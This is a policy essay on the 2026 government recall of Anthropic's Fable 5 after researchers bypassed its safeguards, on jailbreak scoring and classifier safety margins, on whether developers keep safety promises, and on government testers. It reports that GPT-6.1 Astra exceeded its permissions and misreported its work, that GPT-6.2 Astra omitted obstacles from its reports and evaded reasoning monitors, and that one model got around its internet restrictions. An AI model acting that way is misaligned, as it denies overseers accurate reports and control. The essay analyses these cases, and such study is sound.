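The researchers got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. After reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government for two weeks, Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight of the other models it named for the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. The bypass had therefore given the researchers nothing that an attacker couldn't get from other models.

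This contradicts officials' view, reported by Fox Business, that the workaround gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in its conclusion, but the claim is specific and other companies can check it on their own models. However, it shows only that what the researchers obtained was ordinary, and they may not have obtained everything the bypass allowed. An official could reasonably worry that if one team found a small gap within two days of the launch, a hostile team with more time would find a bigger one. UK AISI's unfinished work supported that worry.

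UK AISI had found a way past the safeguards of every system it had tested by the end of 2025, so a rule that any bypass justifies a recall would remove every frontier model from the market. Anthropic made the same point in its statement of 12 June. A usable rule has to specify which bypasses are serious enough to justify a recall.

### The safety margin

Because a classifier can't perfectly identify dangerous requests, Anthropic designs its classifiers to also block some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model.

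To illustrate the margin's drawback, suppose a classifier scores each request's danger from 0 to 100, and 1,000 of every 100,000 requests are harmful.

| Block requests that score above | Harmful requests that get through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 20 | 6,000 |
| 30 | 5 | 20,000 |

Lowering the limit from 80 to 50 stops 80 more harmful requests but blocks 5,000 more harmless ones, or about 63 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it again to 30 stops only 15 more harmful requests and blocks another 14,000 harmless ones, or more than 900 for each.

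The margin also stops small jailbreaks from unlocking dangerous requests. Suppose a change in wording lowers a request's score by 15 points. A dangerous request that should score 90 now scores 75, which gets through if the limit is 80 but is still blocked if the limit is 30. With the limit at 30, the change only helps requests that would have scored between 30 and 45, most of which are harmless. Anthropic considers the Amazon finding a jailbreak of this kind. In its view, the researchers got Fable to do routine defensive work that fell within the margin and was blocked only as a precaution.

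Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the behaviour described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. If Anthropic was right about the finding, users are putting up with these false alarms to prevent something that wasn't dangerous. But Anthropic could now show the government a specific fix.

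Before the launch, Fable's safeguards interrupted 407 of 410 attempts at a benchmark for writing exploits, but only after 27 turns on average. The model may have done some useful work by then, which is one reason Anthropic also keeps customer data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse.

Anthropic reports that researchers from CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the company's summary is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testing centre thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had led the department to act. Anthropic did not say whether CAISI tested the old version before 12 June. If it did, the department either overrode its own testers or did not consult them; otherwise, the department acted before the tests were done.

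### Scoring a jailbreak

In June, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Its first proposal scores each jailbreak on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker, widely available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
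| Breadth | It works for a narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already well known online |

The June dispute was mostly about capability gain and breadth. Testers can measure capability gain by giving the same task to weaker models, and breadth by trying the jailbreak on other tasks. If the two sides had agreed to run these tests first, they could have settled much of the argument in days. The other two criteria concern how fast a jailbreak could cause harm. A 90-minute deadline would be easiest to defend for a jailbreak that scored high on both of those.

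Anthropic's outline does not specify how to combine the scores, what score should lead a government to restrict a model, or who assigns the scores. If the developer scores jailbreaks of its own model, a sceptical official would be in the same position as Bessent on 11 June. Anthropic promised to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

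### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. Fable, the version with the safeguards, stayed offline. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government cared most about which organisations had access, because it could check a list of organisations but not Fable's public users.

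The department withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5, including for foreign partners.

Anthropic made four commitments to the government when the models returned:

- It will give government testers early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic engineers on hand.
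- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and testing standard that all frontier developers share.

The second commitment most directly addresses what went wrong in June, when the government heard about the bypass from an investor in Anthropic. The first goes beyond the June order, which is about measuring a model's capabilities, by also offering Anthropic's safeguards for testing. But Anthropic decides which models qualify, sets no minimum period, and does not promise to wait if the testers object.

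### Whether using a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters take effect without the public consultation that a new regulation normally needs. The department's action was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

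Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries including China and Russia.

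It is doubtful that either covers a chatbot. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Sending a foreigner the weights would probably qualify. But a Fable user only types a request and reads an answer, while the weights stay on computers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners. The department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would be unnecessary if the law already covered it.

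The department's best argument is that a model's answer can itself carry technology abroad. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), written before the letter became public, finds the legal case plausible on this ground, because export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items and an exploit might count. A foreign company can also ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers both arguments and finds them strained. The letter restricted the models rather than particular answers. The regulations also do not treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

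The second ground also fits badly with the scope of the order, because a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence does not obviously justify barring a Canadian lawyer from using Fable. An American legal technology company with staff in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The controls ended a week later.

Four House members, two from each party, put many of these questions to the commerce secretary on 18 June. They asked what evidence he had, whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could resume (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, gave partial answers at a hearing in July. He said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". He added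 that no other department had to approve the letter, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global (2026)).

An order can be effective even if its legal basis is weak. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, so Anthropic would have risked prosecution by keeping the models online while a court decided the case. With a new model due every few months, even a successful lawsuit might end after the models were out of date.

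### GPT-5.6 and the approved customers

OpenAI had been showing officials GPT-5.6 since about the start of June, before the government acted against Anthropic. The White House Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked the company to release it first to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported the request on 25 June and described it as the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

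The preview began the next day with about 20 companies. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI sent names to the government and received feedback on them. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer. At the time of the preview, *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* noted that the public did not know which companies had been chosen or what kinds of organisations they were.

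OpenAI judged that the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was below the company's Critical threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such tests can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. The company would therefore have been cautious even without the government's involvement, though perhaps less so.

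OpenAI agreed to the review but wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. It accepted the limits because it considered them the surest way to a broad release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. Its point about defenders is a good one, since only about 20 companies had the model at first.

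CAISI tested the model during the preview, and OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, whose technical abilities he called impressive (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*). If the changes improved the safeguards, the two-week preview made the release somewhat safer. But CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its assessments in June, so outsiders have only Altman's account of the changes.

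The White House disputed that it had approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted," an official told Axios' *Scoop* in a statement, adding that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

### The two cases compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An export-control letter | None; a request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
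| Criteria | None published; the letter gave no details of the threat | None published; a source cited "Mythos-like" capability |
| Who had access meanwhile | At first nobody; from 26 June, over 100 US organisations for Mythos 5 only | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Duration | 18 days until the controls ended | 13 days from preview to general release |
| Way to appeal | A licence application or a lawsuit | No formal route; OpenAI could refuse |

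The early request disrupted customers much less because nobody depended on GPT-5.6 yet. Fable's users lost a tool they had already built into their work, and companies whose software called Fable automatically had to find a replacement overnight. The early request also gave testers two weeks before the public could misuse GPT-5.6.

However, the request to OpenAI was harder to challenge than the document Anthropic received. That document cited laws, so lawyers could examine it and a customer could sue. OpenAI had only a request and a list of names, and a company that officials left off the list had no decision to appeal. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, who called this an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules.

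### Unsettled risk or an unspoken threat

One explanation for the June restrictions is that voluntary testing had left the danger unresolved, so the government had to act. Considerable evidence supports this. Anthropic launched Fable while UK AISI was still extending a partial jailbreak, and no testing agreement is known to let a government delay a launch. Officials also seem to have followed a rough rule. On 13 June, one told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, and that other models did not exceed that bar. Twelve days later, news broke that officials had applied the rule to Anthropic's main rival, which weakens the suspicion that they were only retaliating against Anthropic.

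But uncertainty about the risk doesn't explain how officials acted. The government knew the launch date and let the launch go ahead. It then demanded a withdrawal within 90 minutes, based on a finding of disputed importance, and tested the repaired version afterwards. If the tests had left a question unanswered, officials could have asked for more time before 9 June, as they later did with OpenAI.

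The other explanation is that companies treated the government's requests as orders because it might use its legal powers if they refused. Someone familiar with the events told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House" after what happened to Fable. A company might agree to a request even if it wasn't certain that refusing would lead to an order. Suppose OpenAI expected to lose 14 days of general sales by agreeing, and saw a one in four chance that refusing would lead to an order keeping the model off the market for 60 days. The expected loss from refusing would be 15 days, so OpenAI would be slightly better off agreeing, even if it believed such an order would be illegal.

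OpenAI may have had other reasons to agree. It had been cooperating before Anthropic's models went offline, it wanted a say in the new framework, and it had its own doubts about what tests could show. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the fear of receiving a letter influenced its decision. Government officials have spoken more openly about their role. Kessler told the House hearing in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the process in the June order. The commerce secretary had written on 30 June that his office worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*. Both remarks are hard to reconcile with the White House's claim that releases don't require permission.

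Both explanations are probably partly right. Doubt about the models gave officials a reason to intervene, and export law gave them a means that the testing agreements lacked. Letting government staff test a model can still fairly be called voluntary, since no American law has been shown to require it. But the word poorly describes the release decision for any model that officials consider as capable as Mythos, because a company can refuse but can't know what will follow.

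Anthropic objected to the procedure, but said on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Amodei had argued for such a power days earlier, with protection against political favouritism. The letter showed that the government could stop a release without any of those protections.

### Releases after July

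Even after the testing framework was ready in August, developers released leading models with limits. OpenAI held back GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities, Google restricted early access to Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI required extra vetting for wider access to GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

According to public accounts of these releases, the developers chose the limits themselves. This could mean that the framework is working as the order intended, with officials raising concerns early and companies addressing them before launch. Or companies may have learned in June to offer limits before anyone asked, which would look much the same from the outside. Distinguishing these explanations would require a case in which a developer disagreed with the government's testers and released its model anyway, or at least a published record of what officials requested. Because the framework's terms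 remain secret, customers who can't get Astra's cyber tools don't know whether OpenAI or the government is responsible.

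## Whether developers keep their promises when keeping them is costly

A promise to test a model places no extra burden on a developer that would have tested it anyway. To find out whether promises change release decisions, researchers need cases where keeping a promise meant losing time, money or customers. They have mostly studied how much companies publish about what they do, which is easier to observe.

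### Scores for the 2023 commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the 15 companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders red-team its models. A company passed an indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator describes.

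Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people assigning the same overall share of passes at random would have agreed about half the time. The researchers blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, then Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Microsoft at 73%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. Each indicator is worth 3.3 points, so each of the top four is only one indicator ahead of the next. These gaps mean little, and the differences between promises are more informative.

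| Promise | Result | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | All 16 companies passed | Companies want customers to know this anyway |
| Help people identify AI-made audio and images | Average of 92% | Half the companies make no such models and passed automatically; the rest averaged 84% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Average of 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
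| Protect model weights from theft | Average of 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |
| Share information with governments | 2 of 16 passed | OpenAI and Anthropic, through their testing agreements |

The paper's main text gives 23% for protecting weights, but the 17% in its abstract fits the scores it reports for individual companies.

A failing score doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish evidence of what they did. The result for protecting model weights is especially hard to interpret, because a company has commercial reasons to prevent theft and good security reasons not to disclose how it does this.

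The scoring can also be lenient. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. None of the 30 indicators covers how soon after a launch the developer published its safety report, or whether a bad test result ever delayed a launch.

The study also can't show that the commitments caused the good behaviour it found. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, these companies may have promised mostly what they were going to do anyway.

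### The frameworks promised in Seoul

One of the Seoul promises is much easier to check, because each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit of February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported in November that eight of the 20 companies that had signed by then had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI). The eight were at least nine months late and faced no penalty, although writing a policy costs a company much less than delaying a model and anyone can see whether it has published one.

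*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that did appear against 65 weighted criteria, drawn from established practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores measure how far each company's text committed it to meeting the criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

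These scores are low partly because the standard is demanding, and nuclear engineers have had decades to develop theirs. The researchers therefore calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice in the twelve frameworks on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could promise far more by adopting practices already in other companies' frameworks.

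The study measures what companies wrote, and the researchers acknowledge that a company may do more or less than its documents suggest. But the wording makes compliance hard to judge. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and do not make clear who has the final say. If a company promises to pause "as appropriate" and then doesn't, no outsider can show that it broke its promise. All twelve companies also scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

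Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that outside checks on whether companies follow their safety frameworks were still limited. Seven of the twelve companies assessed scored zero for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks may be better at helping companies improve their own risk management than at helping others hold them to account.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

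Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in late March 2025 but did not publish its first safety report on the model until mid-April. Critics said the report was late and lacked detail. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them and had labelled the March version experimental.

In the 2023 commitments, companies also promised reports on significant new models but set no deadline, so Google could argue that it had kept to the wording. Calling a model experimental doesn't make it less dangerous if the public can use it, though, and the delay defeated much of the reports' purpose. For about three weeks, people could use the model while outside experts had no published test results to examine.

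Commercial interest is the most likely reason Google's safety report was late. Google was competing closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, writing a report takes time, and there was no fine for publishing it late. Fear of the government is a very unlikely explanation, because the Trump administration had revoked Biden's AI order that January and was not pressing companies for safety reports. Google's staff may instead have thought the promise did not apply until the full release. Internal messages from before the launch could settle this if they showed whether managers knew the report would be late and why they went ahead.

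Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a transparency report by the day of release. Researchers could compare the law with voluntary promises by measuring each company's gap between launch and report before and after the law took effect. If companies that used to be late now publish on time, the law is probably the reason, though the EU's duties, which began five months earlier, would complicate the comparison. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it launched the models, but one on-time report is weak evidence without the company's earlier record.

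### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

Since 2023, Anthropic had promised to pause the training of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, two months after Stelling and colleagues had given its framework the highest score of the twelve they assessed. Under the new version, Anthropic would delay a dangerous model only while it held a "significant lead" over its competitors, according to *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to safety frameworks. Anthropic did announce this change openly.

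Under the new condition, the pledge applies only when keeping it would do the developer fairly little harm. A developer with a year's lead can wait a month and stay ahead, but one with a two-week lead would lose it. The leading companies have recently been close. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* noted that Epoch AI's index of model capabilities put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra almost level in November. With a gap that small, neither company would have had a significant lead.

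Anthropic mainly argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also argued that tests could not show clearly enough when a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The argument about rivals is reasonable, since in the earlier example the developer that waits alone loses $30 million and the dangerous release happens anyway.

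But the timing also fits a commercial explanation. In the same month, Anthropic was finding it harder to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the company's threshold for automated research. Keeping the pledge had cost Anthropic little while models were clearly below the thresholds, and the company dropped it just as keeping it might have become expensive.

The other explanations are weaker. Dropping the pledge conceded nothing in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon early that year, which was over military uses of Claude. California's law had made it riskier to publish a promise the company might not keep, but Anthropic has a separate framework for complying with that law, and a $1 million fine would not have worried it much.

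Knowing whether Anthropic would pause if its rivals did would help separate its stated reason from the commercial one. If its real concern was careless competitors, it should be willing to make a conditional promise, such as to stop training above a certain level once OpenAI and Google agree to do the same. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the industry to coordinate its pace is consistent with this, but a signed agreement that cost Anthropic revenue would be much better evidence. The company's forecasts from early 2026 might also show whether the old pledge was about to hold back a particular model.

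Two months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic still showed restraint by limiting its release of Claude Mythos Preview. But if it had decided not to limit the release, outsiders could no longer have cited the pledge in objecting.

### Why the right to amend matters more than the wording

Suppose that a company considers only what each choice costs it. Let *K* be the cost of keeping a promise in a particular case, *B* the cost of openly breaking it, and *A* the cost of amending it first. The company keeps the promise only if that is cheaper than either alternative:

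*K* < *A* and *K* < *B*.

Suppose keeping a promise means delaying a model at a cost of $100 million. The other costs, also in millions of dollars, are mostly damage to the company's reputation.

| Promise | Cost of breaking it | Cost of amending it | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, easy to amend | 50 | 20 | Amend |
| Firm, easy to amend | 300 | 20 | Amend |
| Vague, hard to amend | 50 | 200 | Break |
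| Firm, hard to amend | 300 | 200 | Keep |

While amending the framework costs only $20 million, the company can amend it instead of breaching it, so firmer wording changes nothing. This is why a framework can score well on its text and still give little assurance about the next release. Firmer wording starts to matter once amending is expensive, because it makes a breach easier to see and therefore more embarrassing.

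Developers can currently amend their commitments easily. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which compares several ways of governing AI, notes that developers revise their commitments unilaterally and that the people affected cannot contest a release. According to the paper, competition is likely to weaken the commitments, because rivals can undercut a company that spends more on safety.

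Publicity can make a promise harder to amend, but only if people notice the change. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without a clear justification. They want companies to log each change and the reason for it, because otherwise outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat. They also recommend stating the acceptable level of risk explicitly. If a company replaces "a 1 in 10,000 chance per year" with "1 in 1,000", readers can see that it now accepts ten times the risk, but if it replaces "severe" harm with "unacceptable" harm, they can't tell whether it accepts more risk or less.

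A notice period would restrain companies more than a log would. California lets a company publish a change up to 30 days after making it. If changes took effect only 90 days after publication, a model due for release next week would still fall under the old rule, so a company could not loosen the rule for it after it failed a test. Requiring an outside body to approve changes would be stricter still.

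Companies need to be able to change their frameworks. A ban on amendments would, for example, have left OpenAI's framework without specified safeguards for Critical models. A reasonable compromise is to let companies strengthen their rules immediately but weaken them only after a delay. This is hard to apply to changes that do both, such as replacing a strict but unreliable test with a better test and a higher threshold.

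The clauses that let companies take rivals' releases into account can loosen a framework without any amendment. If one company releases a hacking model with weak safeguards, a second can argue that its own model adds little danger, and a third can cite both to make the same argument. Each company would be following its published text, but Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the whole industry this way.

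### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report, calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety.

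The model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission or tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe, and it was less honest about what it had and had not done. But it was better at finishing demanding work without help and less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and keeping it from being lazy when it meets an obstacle.

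Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). OpenAI set that bar itself, and in her reported remarks Jain cited no rule in the Preparedness Framework that required the company to hold the model back. OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is therefore good evidence that it will sometimes give up a release after bad test results, but weaker evidence that a written promise made it do so.

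The company had other reasons to be careful that week. It had just paused training of its most capable models, after one of them got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. That model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, but another incident so soon would have been very damaging. AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day, and a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents.

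OpenAI also faced legal pressure. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general had sued the company in June and asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Releasing a model that OpenAI's own tests had found to be deceptive and prone to exceed its permissions would have given him a strong example to cite.

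OpenAI had commercial reasons both to release the model and to shelve it. It went into its annual developer conference without the new model, the day after Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5.5. But businesses don't want an agent that misreports its own work, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. Shelving a model with these faults probably cost less than shelving one that was reliable for customers but too helpful to hackers. In that case, the company would be giving up sales to protect people who aren't its customers.

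OpenAI's internal standard and its interest in a reliable product probably explain the decision best. Fear of government action or a lawsuit may have made the company stricter, and could also explain why it announced the decision so publicly. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what score the model had to reach, whether OpenAI set that score before the tests, and when managers decided. If they decided in early September under an existing rule, it would be less likely that the company was mainly preparing for that week's meetings.

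#### What OpenAI released instead

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. Asianet Newsable reported that the company planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. On 17 November, 50 days after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which may have come from that work. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models, after cutting off their internet access.

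OpenAI had not fully fixed the honesty problem in the new model. Its system card, quoted by thezvi, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. For example, a model might report that it had finished a program without mentioning that it could not run one of the checks. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released the model.

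OpenAI may have lowered its bar for release after seven weeks without a new flagship model. Or the bar may have stayed the same, and GPT-6.1 failed it because it did much worse than GPT-6.2 on the same tests. The second explanation is more plausible given that GPT-6.2 performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests, while GPT-6.1 was clearly worse than Astra. Comparing all three models' scores on the same tests with the required score would show which explanation is right.

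Even then, the scores might make the newest model look better than it is. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi argues that tests become more misleading as models improve, so similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

OpenAI did accept a commercial cost in releasing GPT-6.2 Astra. In one internal test on recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine, the model ran its own code on the target in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI classified the new model as Critical and tightened its default limits on cyber help. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged this made the model less useful than its predecessor for permitted security work. At launch, OpenAI planned to offer a version with fewer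 cyber refusals only to a small, separately approved group.

These safeguards are better evidence that OpenAI follows its framework than the shelving of GPT-6.1 is, because the framework requires safeguards for a Critical model and these made the product worse for some paying customers. But OpenAI also knew that the government had restricted two releases in June, and it may have added the safeguards partly to avoid a third restriction.

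Public documents aren't enough to distinguish these motives. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outsiders verify developers' safety claims using deep, secure access to non-public information. An auditor with such access could compare the test results with the minutes of the release decision and check whether anyone changed the required score between the tests and the decision. Transluce's assessment of OpenAI, planned for early 2027, may come closest to this kind of audit because it should cover release decisions.

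### Which promises held without outside checks

Companies have reliably kept promises that also helped them sell their models, such as reporting what a model can do. They have also shown restraint when no written rule, including their own frameworks, clearly required it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's partial halt of work on GPT-6 Astra in August is the best example of a developer following a written rule, but the company itself decided how much work had to stop and when the safeguards were good enough.

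Companies kept their promises less reliably when doing so brought them little benefit and nobody outside could insist on it. Eight Seoul signatories missed the deadline for a framework, Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro after the launch, and Anthropic withdrew its pause pledge before it had to act on it. These cases differ in seriousness. Anthropic changed its promise openly and gave reasons, which is more honest than quietly ignoring it, but the change still removed the protection.

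The voluntary commitment to share information with governments was as vague as the others in 2023, but testing agreements later complemented it by making it specific and adding a government agency as a second party. By the end of 2024, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they were keeping the commitment. Both had signed agreements that gave a particular agency access to their models, so the agency could notice if they stopped. Google and Microsoft have since signed agreements too, so if Wang and colleagues repeated their study, the number of companies able to show this would rise from two to at least four.

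A testing agreement can't do the same for a promise to withhold a dangerous model unless the testers know the company's threshold and can tell someone when the company ignores it. As far as the public knows, the US agreements provide for neither. A framework that the company can rewrite alone also can't safely replace a law. If Congress had accepted Anthropic's pause pledge in 2023 instead of passing a legal duty to pause, it would have had neither the pledge nor the law by March 2026.

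## Whether government testers are able and independent enough

A testing agreement can hold a developer to its commitments only if the government's testers can find important problems and are free to report them. The American centre, CAISI, has skilled staff but little money, and in June 2026 White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of models. UK AISI has far more money and publishes many of its results, but it can test an American model before release only if the developer agrees. For several weeks that autumn, the White House wanted two developers to refuse UK AISI access to their models until American agencies had tested them.

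### What a government can add

Government specialists may know things about attackers that no company does. For instance, an intelligence agency might have watched a criminal group break into power companies and learned which steps take the group longest. The agency's testers could then check whether a new model would speed up those steps. A developer without this knowledge has to guess what real attackers find difficult.

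A government also earns nothing from a launch. If acting on a test result would cost the developer $100 million, its managers have a strong reason to doubt the result that a civil servant doesn't share. But governments have other interests, so a government tester can be independent of the developer without being neutral. President Trump wants American companies to stay ahead of their foreign rivals. Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, told reporters that he was looking for the "sweet spot" between encouraging AI and making it safe, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An intelligence agency may also want to use a model's hacking skills itself.

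Governments are also well placed to compare companies, because rivals rarely show each other unreleased models. UK AISI ran models from OpenAI and Anthropic on the same simulated networks, so it could see whose models were ahead.

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts AI testing with car safety. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. Once an AI product is on sale, a government can test it with similar freedom, as GAO did in its covert test with accounts that anyone could buy. Before release, only the developer can provide access. Unless a law compels the developer to cooperate, testers have to accept its terms to look for dangers early, or wait until the public has the model too if they want full independence.

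### CAISI's money and staff

CAISI received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI policy publication Transformer, reports that UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff.

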